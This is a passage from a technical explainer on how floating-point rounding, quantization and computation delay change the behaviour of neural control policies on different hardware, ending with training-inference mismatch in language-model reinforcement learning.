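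Kernels also differ in where they round. Some processors can multiply and add in one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. For example, when computing 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 with three significant digits, separate instructions round the product from 1.0201 to 1.02 and then return 0. The combined instruction subtracts before it rounds, so it returns 0.0001.

Graph optimization changes the calculation at a higher level. If a layer multiplies its result by a constant, an optimizer may multiply the weights by that constant in advance to save time. The two versions are mathematically equal but round differently. The optimizer's changes may also depend on the processor, so the same exported file can result in different calculations on two machines.

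The number format can change too. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), PyTorch by default uses a shortened format called TF32 for convolutions, the operations that process images, on NVIDIA GPUs since the Ampere generation. TF32 keeps only the first ten binary digits of each input's fractional part, so 0.785398 becomes about 0.785156. That error is 280 times the difference in the forum post. A policy that uses camera images can therefore change when it moves from an older GPU to a newer one, even if no one edits a setting. AMD's MI300 GPUs also differ from NVIDIA's in that they round down when adding in this format, rather than to the nearest value.

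### Up to 26 answers from 75 platforms

In the broadest measurement, from 2023, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme ran image classifiers in TensorFlow on 75 platforms, 64 using CPUs and 11 using GPUs (*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*). For one model and one input, the platforms produced up to 26 different lists of class probabilities. The label with the highest probability rarely changed, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the differences.

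On two-core machines, nine generations of Intel and AMD processors fell into five groups, with identical outputs within each group. The groups largely matched the instruction widths that the processors support. With 16 or more cores, only three groups remained, because each core had too little work to fill the widest instructions.

Outputs differed more among the GPUs, and each GPU's output was distinctive enough to identify it. TensorFlow has several algorithms for convolution, and it times them before the first run to find the fastest. Small variations in timing can change its choice, so a GPU may not repeat its own results as it normally does. On one P100 GPU, 33 runs with the same input used six different sequences of algorithms and gave four different outputs.

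Small control policies should show smaller differences than these classifiers. Many have no convolutions, and Schlögl and colleagues found the deviations grow with the number of multiplications in a layer. However, the researchers switched off XLA, a TensorFlow compiler that optimizes a network for particular hardware, so their count excludes any differences it might cause. The forum user's network had random weights, but that probably made little difference. In the one layer Schlögl and colleagues tested for this, the processors fell into the same groups with random weights as with trained ones.

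### Reconstructing and fixing GPU arithmetic

More recent work has traced the differences between GPUs to individual instructions. Modern NVIDIA GPUs have tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that software controls how the blocks are combined, but can't change the order of addition inside an instruction.

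*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four products: 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. The exact sum is 0.002, but while an A100 GPU returns 0.0020, an L40S returns 0. The researchers tested the tensor cores with carefully chosen inputs, worked out the rounding rules, and wrote a CPU program that follows them. The program reproduced products of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices bit for bit.

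NVIDIA doesn't disclose how its matrix library, cuBLAS, divides its sums into subtotals. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, found the divisions using a row that was all zeros except for a tiny number, a large number and the large number's negative. The tiny number is lost to rounding if cuBLAS adds the large number to the same subtotal, but survives if the large pair cancels in a separate one. Moving the large pair along the row therefore shows where each subtotal ends.

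Yang and colleagues then wrote their own kernels and tested them on 110,813 matrix shapes. The results matched cuBLAS's exactly for all but 60 shapes, where a bug made cuBLAS leave out the end of the sum. For large multiplications, the kernels ran at 56–93% of cuBLAS's speed. Kernels like these let two programs produce the same results on the same model of GPU, but they don't make results match across different GPUs, because cuBLAS's method depends on the GPU.

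Different processors need a shared rule to produce the same results. *Verde* (2025) rewrites common operations so that they add numbers in the same order on every device. *CertiSum* (2026) points out that implementations with different fixed orders will still disagree. As an alternative, it describes adding the numbers in an accumulator wide enough to avoid rounding, then rounding once at the end, so that every order gives the same bits. Yang and colleagues estimate that such exact methods take several times the work. That is a heavy burden for a large model, but probably acceptable for a policy with two layers of 64 units.

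### How a small error grows

Suppose two copies of a robot run the same policy from almost the same state. If d(0) is the initial gap between their states, the gap after t steps is roughly

d(t) = d(0) × e^(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. The gap grows if λ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. Take the forum post's 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ as the initial gap. With λ = 0.1 per step, the gap reaches 0.1 after about 117 steps, little more than half a second in Upkie's 200-hertz loop. With λ = −0.1, it has fallen below 10⁻¹¹ by then.

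Two processors can produce different outputs at every step, not only at the first. If each step adds another 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ to the gap in the same direction, the gap reaches 0.1 after about 93 steps with the positive exponent but levels off at about 9 × 10⁻⁶ with the negative one.

More precise arithmetic delays the gap's growth but doesn't prevent it. Double precision has 29 more binary digits than float32, so a comparable first error would be about 500 million times smaller. With λ = 0.1, the gap would still reach 0.1 after about 318 steps. The formula applies only while the gap is small, because a robot's joints have a limited range of motion.

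### Trained policies that amplify small changes

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the exponent for trained policies on seven simulated tasks. The three simple tasks are steering a point to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. In the other four, a two-legged Walker stands, walks or runs, or a Cheetah runs. The researchers trained three policies on each task with each of three algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. They then shifted the state by 10⁻⁴ and measured how quickly the gap grew over 1,000 steps.

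On the simple tasks, SAC and TD3 policies had negative exponents, meaning the runs converged, while Dreamer V3's exponents were slightly positive. On the Walker and Cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced positive exponents. A controller that did nothing had an exponent of zero on every task, so the policies caused the divergence. The gap between runs stayed bounded, however, so two Walkers can fall out of step while both keep walking.

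In one test, Young and Pugeault changed a walking Walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees, which in radians is about ten times the difference in the forum post. The runs separated after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied considerably. They didn't change the processor in these experiments, but a rounding error of the same size would affect the closed loop in the same way.

### Training policies to be less sensitive

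Young and Pugeault proposed a sensitivity penalty for Dreamer V3, which learns to predict how the world will respond to its actions. With the penalty, Dreamer V3 makes three random predictions from the same state and is trained to reduce the spread between them as well as to increase the reward.

| Task | Exponent without penalty | Exponent with penalty | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
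|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to target | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 |
| Balance pole | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 |
| Swing pole up | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 |
| Walker stands | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 |
| Walker walks | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 |
| Walker runs | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 |
| Cheetah runs | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 |

The exponent fell on six tasks but became negative on only one. On the Walker walking task, the difference from the forum post would take 83 steps to grow to 0.1, instead of 72. The penalty was more useful against random noise in the observations, where it improved the reward on four of six tasks and made little difference on the other two.

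A later method reduced the exponents much further. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, ran each trained policy from 128 starting states and kept the run with the highest reward. They then trained the policy further to follow that run, with a new reward at each step:

reward = 1 / (5.67 × distance² + 1)

Here, distance is how far the next observation is from the corresponding point in the recorded run. A perfect match earns 1, and a distance of 1 earns 0.15. The table gives the exponents for SAC policies and the number of steps an error of 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ would take to reach 0.1, according to the error-growth formula.

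| Task | Exponent before | Exponent after | Steps to 0.1 before | Steps to 0.1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker stands | 0.0433 | 0.0036 | 269 | 3,240 |
| Walker walks | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 176 | 2,482 |
| Walker runs | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 139 | 1,100 |
| Humanoid stands | 0.0654 | 0.0057 | 178 | 2,046 |
| Humanoid walks | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 61 | 3,431 |
| Humanoid runs | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 57 | 2,916 |

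Episodes last 1,000 steps, so after the extra training the gap would stay below 0.1 for the whole episode. The walking humanoid's reward rose from 919.6 to 939.7, while the running Walker's fell from 758.8 to 735.1.

The results for PPO are weaker. The paper describes a roughly tenfold reduction for both algorithms, but PPO's exponents fell by factors of only 1.3 to 3.2 on five tasks and rose on the sixth. PPO had also barely learned to control the humanoid. Its walking reward was 27.6 out of a possible 1,000, and the extra training lowered it to 3.7. A robot lying on the floor can also be insensitive to small changes, so a low exponent is not evidence of good control.

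### Choosing between separate actions

When a policy chooses from a list of separate actions, rounding usually leaves the choice unchanged but occasionally changes it completely. If steering left scores 1.2000003 and steering right scores 1.2000000, an error of 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ can reverse the decision.

How often such flips happen depends on how many decisions are nearly tied. If the best action's lead were equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, an error of this size could flip at most one decision in about 1.2 million. At 60 decisions a second, that is at most one flip every five hours or so. A flip may not lower the return, because if the scores estimate future reward accurately, nearly tied actions are about equally good.

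Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026), in *Faynt*, compared two versions of a program that runs a policy for the video game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*. The versions used different kernels on the same processor. The policy chooses among 728 button combinations and 85 stick positions. Its scores differed by up to 0.00064 between the versions, but none of the 4,800 top choices changed. When the versions drew actions at random from the same seed, they also chose the same actions for 1,200 frames, or 20 seconds of play. The game states came from a recording, so this wasn't a full closed-loop test.

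*Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) reports far more flips between two GPUs. Its network assigns each frame of a robot's movement a code from a fixed set, and 2.5–8% of 10,240 assignments differed between an A30 and an A100. A policy that acted on these codes would have behaved differently in those frames, though the codes themselves aren't motor commands.

### Complete runs on different hardware

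*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) compared rollouts of one simulated robot-arm task on two different CPUs, keeping the policy, starting state and type of GPU the same. The simulator's state differed after the first step, the camera images from step 54, the policy's actions from step 58 and the outcome from step 88. The difference therefore began in the physics simulation and affected the policy's actions only after it appeared in the camera images.

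Changing the GPU affected the policy sooner. On one benchmark, the actions diverged at step 10. On another, they diverged from the first step, but both runs failed. On a third, the runs diverged within the first steps, and their success differed from step 18 onward. These individual runs are evidence that a different processor can change an outcome, but they don't establish how often it does.

The average success rate changes less. *RoboDojo* (2026) tested policies on several GPUs and found that the standard deviation of the success rate was at most 1.1 percentage points. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026) reports a similar spread across GPUs on one benchmark but differences of several points on another. Chance explains part of this variation, because the policies choose actions partly at random. With 480 episodes per run, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up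 to 2.3 points. The simulators also draw the camera images slightly differently on different GPUs, so none of these tests measures the effect of the network's arithmetic alone.

The average success rate can stay the same on a different processor even when individual episodes end differently, as long as equal numbers change from success to failure and from failure to success. *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* (2026) compared three borderline episodes on two GPUs. Two were bitwise identical, but in the third the robot succeeded on one GPU and failed on the other.

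### When feedback absorbs rounding and when it amplifies it

No study appears to have measured one trained policy's return across a wide range of processors. The robot studies ran closed loops on only a few processors, and Schlögl and colleagues, who tested many, did not run closed loops. An experiment could fill this gap by keeping the simulator on one machine and running only the network on each of the others, so that any difference in return came from the network's arithmetic.

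Until someone does this, the exponents are the best guide. When a task rewards holding a fixed position, as balancing a pole does, rounding errors should stay small because the policy keeps correcting every deviation. They are more likely to grow in walking and running. Young and Pugeault attribute this partly to the reward. The walking humanoid's reward depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so training does little to make the policy correct small differences in its limbs. Errors also have more time to grow in long episodes, and if the threshold for success is strict, a small difference can change the result.

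Rounding matters less on a real robot than in these simulations. Sensor noise is usually far larger than 8.6 × 10⁻⁷, so no two runs are identical even on the same processor, and a policy that works reliably already tolerates bigger errors. The processor matters more when someone compares two policies on a few borderline episodes. Developers can estimate a policy's sensitivity on one computer, as Young and Pugeault did, by starting two simulations 10⁻⁴ apart and checking whether they converge.

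## Policies on small onboard computers: fewer bits and added delay

A policy's outputs on two desktop processors differ at around the sixth or seventh digit. Rounding on a small robot can be far coarser, because engineers often store the network's numbers in 8 bits or fewer to save memory and time. The robot's computer also has limited time to calculate each output. On a drone, for example, the same chip must produce motor commands at a fixed rate, estimate the drone's position and handle its radio messages.

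### A policy on a drone's microcontroller

The Crazyflie is a drone that weighs 27 grams with its battery. Its main chip is a microcontroller, a small self-contained computer, with a 168-megahertz processor and 192 kilobytes of memory. That is far too little to run Python and PyTorch. *RLtools* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2023) describes a C++ library that can run on such chips because it needs no other software. The table gives the paper's timings on five boards, in microseconds per action, for a network with 13 inputs, two layers of 64 units and four outputs.

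| Board | Plain C++ code | Chip maker's library | Optimized code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazyflie | 743 | 478 | 293 |
| Pixhawk 6C | 133 | 93 | 53 |
| Teensy 4.1 | 64 | 45 | 41 |
| ESP32 | 4,282 | 279 | 333 |
| ESP32-C3 | 8,716 | 6,950 | 6,645 |

At 100 decisions a second, a policy has 10,000 microseconds for each decision. The optimized network would use 3% of that time on the Crazyflie and 66% on the ESP32-C3.

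In *RAPTOR* (2025), Eschmann, Albani and Loianno trained one network with only 2,084 parameters to fly many different drones. Its 22 inputs are the drone's position, orientation, velocity, rotation rate and previous action, and its outputs go directly to the four motors. They first trained 1,000 policies by reinforcement learning, each for a simulated drone with its own mass, size and motors. They then trained the small network to imitate all of these policies, with no input identifying the drone. The network is recurrent, so it can use its memory of recent commands and movements to adapt to the drone.

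The policy flew ten real drones, from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, without retraining. On the least powerful ones, it used less than 10% of the available computing time. When the drones flew a figure eight every 5.5 seconds, the average tracking error was 0.20 metres. On the Crazyflie it was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 for a policy trained only for that drone. Another group's navigation system, *VLN on the Fly* (2026), also runs the policy on its flight controller without retraining. The open-source autopilot PX4 includes the policy as a module, though PX4's *RAPTOR* page still labels it experimental.

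A recurrent policy needs the right update rate as well as enough computing time. This one was trained with 10-millisecond steps. If a flight controller ran it 500 times a second without adjustment, its memory would advance five times too fast. The released code supports faster control loops by advancing the memory only once every few cycles.

### How quantization works

An 8-bit number can take 256 values. If these are spread evenly from −2 to 2, the step between them is 4/256 = 0.0156. To store a weight of 0.73, the program divides it by the step, gets 46.7 and rounds it to 47, which represents 0.734. With fewer bits, the steps soon become very coarse.

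| Bits | Values | Step | What 0.73 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.0156 | 0.734 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The chip can then multiply whole numbers. With the same step of 1/64, an input of 1.5 becomes 96, and 47 × 96 = 4,512. The chip adds up such products in a wider integer and rescales the total at the end. Rescaling this one product gives 4,512 / (64 × 64) = 1.102, close to the exact 1.095.

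The range matters as much as the number of bits. If a single weight in a layer is 16, the program has to either clip that weight or stretch the range to ±16, which increases the 8-bit step to 0.125 for every weight in the layer. Giving each unit in the layer its own scale limits the resulting error to the unit with the large weight.

The simplest method, post-training quantization, rounds a policy after training, so the policy can't adapt to the rounding. Quantization-aware training applies the rounding during training. It keeps a full-precision copy of each weight but uses the rounded value to calculate the action. With 3 bits, a weight of 0.73 rounds to 0.5. If training raises the full-precision copy to 0.76, the rounded value jumps to 1, and training can adjust the other weights to compensate.

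Rounding makes training difficult because the training algorithm uses slopes to decide how to change each weight, and the slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. The usual solution, called the straight-through estimator, is to treat the slope as 1 when calculating the changes.

### Early results with 8 bits

Lam, Chitlangia and colleagues (2019), in *QuaRL*, ran an early broad test of quantization in reinforcement learning. They trained policies for Atari games and simulated control tasks with several algorithms, then rounded the policies to 8 bits. Return fell by an average of 2% to 5%, but individual results varied widely. With PPO, the return went from 2,274 to 2,268 for a walking robot and from 400 to 368 for the game Breakout. With DQN, which learns a score for each available action, the return fell from 214 to 78 in Breakout but rose from 1,433 to 2,024 in Ms. Pac-Man.

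With quantization-aware training, returns generally held up down to 5 or 6 bits.

Lam and colleagues also ran three drone-navigation policies on a Raspberry Pi.

| Policy | Success, float32 | Success, 8-bit | Time, float32 (ms) | Time, 8-bit (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 45% | 0.147 | 0.124 |
| Medium | 74% | 60% | 133 | 9.5 |
| Large | 86% | 75% | 208 | 11 |

These losses are hard to reconcile with the paper's general conclusion that 8-bit quantization reduces performance little or not at all. Quantization was not worthwhile for the small policy, since it lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points and saved only 0.02 milliseconds. The large policy benefited much more. Its 8-bit version succeeded about as often as the medium float32 policy and ran 12 times faster. The researchers attribute the large speedups to a shortage of memory, which forced the Pi to fetch parts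 of the float32 networks from slow storage. Quantization would speed up the policies less on a device with enough memory.

### Policies with 2-bit and 3-bit weights

More recent work uses far fewer bits. In *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) trained policies for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular calculation. Floating-point arithmetic takes a lot of space on such a chip, so the network uses only integers once its inputs have been converted. The researchers quantized the policies from the start of training and tested them on five simulated robots in MuJoCo.

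For each robot, they looked for the smallest network that matched the float32 policies. The table gives the networks they chose, the float32 return with its standard deviation over ten training runs, and the estimated time per action.

| Robot | Units per layer | Bits inside the network | Bits per input | Float32 return | Time (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16 | 3 | 4 | 6,300 ± 500 | 15.4 |
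| Walker2d | 128 | 2 | 3 | 5,000 ± 400 | 162.2 |
| Ant | 64 | 2 | 3 | 5,100 ± 900 | 2.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 256 | 3 | 8 | 11,100 ± 1,200 | 243.2 |
| Hopper | 16 | 2 | 6 | 2,700 ± 700 | 0.2 |

A quantized policy counted as a match if its average return was within one standard deviation of the float32 average, so a Walker2d policy could lose 8% of its return and still match, while a Hopper policy could lose 26%.

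The inputs usually needed more bits than the rest of the network. HalfCheetah's return began to fall when its inputs had 5 bits. Kresse and Lampert suggest that coarse inputs make similar sensor readings indistinguishable, and later layers can't recover the lost detail. For example, if a 3-bit input covers −2 to 2, readings of 0.3 and 0.7 both become 0.5. Deeper in the network, many units carry overlapping information, so an error in one matters less.

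The quantized policies also handled random input noise at least as well as the float32 policies did. This may help on a real robot, but the researchers tested only in simulation. Their timings come from chip-design software and exclude input conversion and the final scaling of the outputs.

The results look much better than those in *QuaRL*, where two of the same robots lost considerable return at 4 to 5 bits. However, *QuaRL* introduced quantization only halfway through training and used different versions of the tasks. Other evidence is mixed. Kresse and Lampert cite a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues in which even 8-bit quantization-aware training performed worse than float32 on MuJoCo tasks. They also cite an experiment by Gil and colleagues with a real pendulum, in which the policy kept most of its return with 4-bit weights but lost much of it with 3-bit weights.

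### Trading precision for speed

On a very slow chip, lower-precision numbers can improve control by allowing more frequent decisions. In *Control of Microrobots with Reinforcement Learning under On-Device Compute Constraints*, Liu, Viswanadha and colleagues (2025) trained a walking policy for a four-legged robot about a centimetre long. Its chip runs at 5 megahertz, and the policy needs 11,776 multiplications per action. The chip computed at most 5 actions a second in float32, and about 48 with 8-bit integers and a separate scale for each unit. Using a single scale for each layer raised this to 53 but made the rounding coarser.

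The policy was trained at 120 actions a second. In simulation, the float32 version at that rate had a speed error of 1.3 millimetres per second, compared with 4.5 for the 8-bit version at 48 actions a second. The two versions differ in both precision and update rate, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra error came from each. It also understates the benefit of quantization on this chip, where the float32 version runs at only 5 actions a second.

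The update rate mattered more for faster gaits. A trot still worked well at 48 actions a second, while an intermediate gait needed about 60 and a gallop about 85. Since computing time is inversely proportional to clock speed, a gallop would need a chip running at about 8.9 megahertz. Liu and colleagues therefore propose choosing the gait to suit the power available for computing.

The four-legged microrobot did not yet exist, so the chip controlled a simulated one. Because the simulation paused while the chip calculated each action, the test included the slower update rate but not the movement a real robot would make in that time. The researchers also ran the 8-bit policy on a larger robot at 60 updates a second. It walked acceptably over uneven ground, but they didn't measure its performance.

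### Whether policies suffer more than classifiers

Haj Yahmed and colleagues argue that the closed loop makes policies harder to quantize. Lam and colleagues question this because policies often train with random noise in their actions, which teaches them to recover from small errors.

Both arguments are plausible but inconclusive. The earlier rounding experiments showed that a closed loop can amplify an error or correct it. Exploration noise partly averages out, as sensor noise did for the dancing G1, but a quantized network makes the same error every time it receives the same input. A policy that tolerates random errors might still handle a constant error badly. For example, a drone whose commands are always slightly too weak may settle a little below its target height.

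The number of bits alone is a poor predictor of how much performance a policy loses, since the task, the learning algorithm and the use of quantization during training all seem to matter. The drone-navigation policies lost 11 to 15 percentage points of success at 8 bits, yet Kresse and Lampert matched float32 performance with 2 or 3 bits inside the network.

None of these studies compared policies directly with classifiers. Comparing a 5% loss of return with a 5% loss of accuracy would also be misleading, because returns have no common scale. A fairer experiment could use a single policy that chooses among discrete actions. Researchers would record its observations and choices, then measure the quantized version's error as a classifier by counting how often it chose differently on the same observations. They would then let the quantized version control the task and measure the loss of return.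 Comparing the two results across many tasks would show when the closed loop makes quantization errors worse.

### A world that does not wait

Quantization shortens the time a policy takes to compute an action but doesn't eliminate it. Most training programs ignore this delay. The simulator pauses while the policy chooses an action, then continues from the state the policy observed. A real robot keeps moving during the calculation. At 50 decisions a second, a step lasts 20 milliseconds, so an action that takes 30 milliseconds to compute is based on an observation that is one and a half steps old. A drone flying at 3 metres per second moves 9 centimetres in those 30 milliseconds.

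Computing the action is only one source of delay. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) divides the total into the time to observe the state, compute the action and apply it. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) also distinguishes latency, the time from observation to action, from throughput, the number of actions per second. A computer that takes 30 milliseconds per action and handles one at a time produces about 33 actions a second. If it can overlap the calculations, it may reach 50 a second, but each action will still be based on an observation made 30 milliseconds earlier.

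Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, built the delay into the mathematical description of the task. In the usual description, the policy chooses action a(t) from state s(t), and the two together determine the next state:

a(t) ~ π(· | s(t))

s(t+1) ~ p(· | s(t), a(t))

Here π is the policy, p describes how the world responds, and "~" means that the quantity on the left is drawn from the probabilities on the right. In the real-time version, the policy has exactly one step to choose. While it calculates, the robot carries out the previous choice:

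a(t+1) ~ π(· | s(t), a(t))

s(t+1) ~ p(· | s(t), a(t))

The policy now takes the action in progress as an input as well as the state. For example, if a balancing robot leans forward by 0.05 radians while its wheels are carrying out a strong forward command, the lean will have shrunk by the time the next command takes effect, whereas it will have grown if the current command is zero. The best next command is different in these two cases, even though the observed state can be the same.

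This formulation is equivalent to a constant delay of one step, so existing algorithms can still learn if the state includes the previous action, though they may learn less well. When Ramstedt and Pal switched SAC from tasks that wait for each action to real-time versions of the same tasks, its performance fell. Some loss is expected because delayed control is harder. But SAC also has to learn from experience that its chosen action has no effect until the next step, which its designers already know. Ramstedt and Pal built this fact into a new algorithm, Real-Time Actor-Critic, which outperformed SAC in the real-time tasks.

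If a calculation takes 30 milliseconds and commands can change only at the start of each 20-millisecond step, the new action takes effect two steps after the observation. The policy's input must therefore include both actions that will run before then. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) generalizes the formulation further by letting the agent decide how many steps to spend on each calculation. The environment keeps running during the calculation, using a default action if the agent has submitted nothing.

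### Delays on real drones

The clearest measurements come from delays outside the network. A drone's motors need time to change speed. In *Learning to Fly in Seconds* (2023), Eschmann, Albani and Loianno modelled this lag for the Crazyflie with the formula

share of the speed change completed after t seconds = 1 − e^(−t / 0.15)

After one 10-millisecond control step, the motor has completed 6% of the change, and after 150 milliseconds it has completed 63%. A policy that observes only the drone's current position and movement can't tell how fast the motors are turning or how their speed is about to change. The researchers therefore simulated this lag during training and gave the policy a history of its recent actions.

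They tested each measure by leaving it out. For each version, they trained 50 policies from different random starting points and flew the first ten on a real Crazyflie. The table gives the number of flights without a crash.

| Training | Holding position, 300,000 training steps | Figure eight, 300,000 steps | Figure eight, 3,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
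| Without action history | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Without simulated motor lag | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Longer training increased the average simulated flight of policies without an action history from 173 to 300 steps, but it made them worse on the real drone, where the longer-trained versions always crashed. Eschmann and colleagues suspect that these policies had adapted too closely to the simulated drone.

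Late velocity readings seem to have made some drones bob slowly up and down in the *RAPTOR* flights. These drones took their velocity directly from an external camera system, without the filter that other drones used to combine it with onboard measurements. Eschmann and colleagues suspected a communication delay, and reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity by 10 to 30 milliseconds. The policy is especially sensitive to this delay because it uses changes in velocity to estimate how strongly the drone responds to its commands.

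Their remedy was to correct the velocity with the drone's accelerometer. If a drone accelerates upward at 2 metres per second squared and its velocity reading arrives 20 milliseconds late, the reading is 0.04 metres per second too low. Adding up the recent accelerations supplies roughly the missing amount. Small accelerometer errors would also add up over time, so the program lets older readings fade:

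correction = α × previous correction + acceleration × time step

with α slightly below 1. This substantially reduced the bobbing without any retraining. The researchers also suggest simulating random delays in future training, so that the policy doesn't rely on a perfectly timed velocity.

On these small drones, running the policy causes the smallest delay. The *RLtools* network takes 0.3 milliseconds to run on a Crazyflie, while velocity data can be 10 to 30 milliseconds late and the motors respond over about 150 milliseconds. Quantizing such a network would therefore hardly make the drone respond sooner.

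### When the network itself is slow

A large network can take several control steps to compute one action. The simplest response is to repeat the last action until a new one is ready. *RT-HCP* (2025), a paper on learning directly on robots, warns that this can worsen performance when the surroundings change quickly.

Another approach is to run the network's layers in parallel, like stations on an assembly line. If a network has four layers that take 10 milliseconds each, it can produce an action every 10 milliseconds instead of every 40. Each action still depends on an observation from 40 milliseconds earlier. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces this delay with skip connections, which pass newer information directly to later layers. The network then combines this newer, less processed information with older information that has passed through more layers.

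Training can also prepare a policy for different update rates. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) describes one such method, the Time-Aware World Model of Nhu and colleagues, which trains with time steps of many lengths.

Large robot policies that process images and language often produce a chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in one calculation. The robot can carry out one chunk while the computer prepares the next. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026), which fine-tunes such policies with reinforcement learning, describes the timing. If a calculation takes three control steps, the computer starts it three steps before the current chunk runs out. The first three actions of the new chunk are out of date by the time it is ready, so the robot starts with the fourth.

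Two consecutive chunks may not fit together smoothly, because the policy calculated them from different observations. A method called real-time chunking makes the new chunk continue from the old one, but it still uses only the observation from the start of the calculation. If an object slips from the robot's hand just after that observation, the policy will calculate the whole next chunk as if the robot were still holding it.

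## Language models trained with one engine and sampled with another

A language model trained by reinforcement learning moves to another program after every update, whereas a robot's policy usually moves only once, when training ends. The inference engine writes answers to a batch of problems. The training engine then adjusts the model's weights according to how the answers scored and sends the new weights back to the inference engine for the next batch. If the two engines calculate different probabilities from the same weights, the difference affects what the model learns as well as how it behaves afterwards.

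### Why training uses two engines

A language model has to finish each token, a word or piece of a word, before it can calculate the next, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes through the network. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang speed this up by working on many answers at once and storing intermediate results for reuse.

The training engine receives complete answers, so it can process all their tokens in one pass, but it must also work out how each weight should change. FSDP and Megatron, two common training engines, do this for very large models by dividing the work among many GPUs. The training engine could also write the answers, but it isn't designed for that and would slow down what is already the slow part of training.

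### Tokens as actions

In the terms used for robots, a language model's observation is the problem plus the text written so far, and its action is the next token. The network calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the inference engine draws one at random according to those probabilities. A rollout is a complete answer. In mathematics training, the reward is typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

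GRPO, a widely used algorithm, generates several answers to each problem and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The training engine then updates the model to make the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable.

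The simplest form of reinforcement learning is on-policy, which means that the policy being updated also generates the answers. If the program generating the answers has different token probabilities, some tokens appear too often in the batch and others too rarely. For example, if that program chooses a token with probability 0.10 and the policy being updated would choose it with probability 0.05, the token appears twice as often as it should and has twice the influence it should on the update.

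Many algorithms accept a little of this to save time. They divide each batch into parts and update the weights after each part, so an older version of the policy wrote the answers in the later parts. To keep track of the change, they calculate a probability ratio for each token:

r = probability under the current weights / probability under the weights that wrote the answer

PPO, from which GRPO derives, limits the change by clipping this ratio. With a limit of 0.2, training tries to increase

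min(r × advantage, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage)

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. If a token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.65, r is 1.3. With a positive advantage, the expression stays at 1.2 × advantage, so training gains nothing by raising the probability further.

### A small difference at every token

Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, define the training-inference mismatch of a token as

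δ = log(probability in the training engine) − log(probability in the inference engine)

with the same weights and the same preceding text in both. If the probabilities are 0.5000 and 0.4995, δ is 0.001.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the values of δ add up:

probability of the answer in the training engine / probability in the inference engine = e^(sum of δ)

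If δ is 0.001 at each of 1,000 tokens, the sum is 1 and the ratio is about 2.7. If the sign of δ is random at each token instead, the differences largely cancel, so the sum is typically about 0.03 in either direction and the ratio stays within a few percent of 1.

In practice, the signs of δ aren't entirely random. The inference engine samples from its own probabilities, so it tends to draw tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the training engine does, making δ negative on average for those tokens. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) reports an average of −0.00065 for a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose answers averaged about 5,600 tokens. These figures imply that a typical answer was about 39 times less probable in the training engine than in the inference engine. For Qwen3-8B-Base, which had a smaller mismatch and answers of about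 1,070 tokens, the factor was 1.5.

Longer answers can also make the update less accurate. The ratio in PPO and GRPO compares the probabilities of one token at a time and doesn't account for a different policy having also generated the text before it. Li and Liu (2025) show that the upper limit on the resulting error in the update grows with the square of the answer's length. An answer ten times as long therefore has a limit a hundred times as high, though real errors may be much smaller.

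### The discovery in 2025

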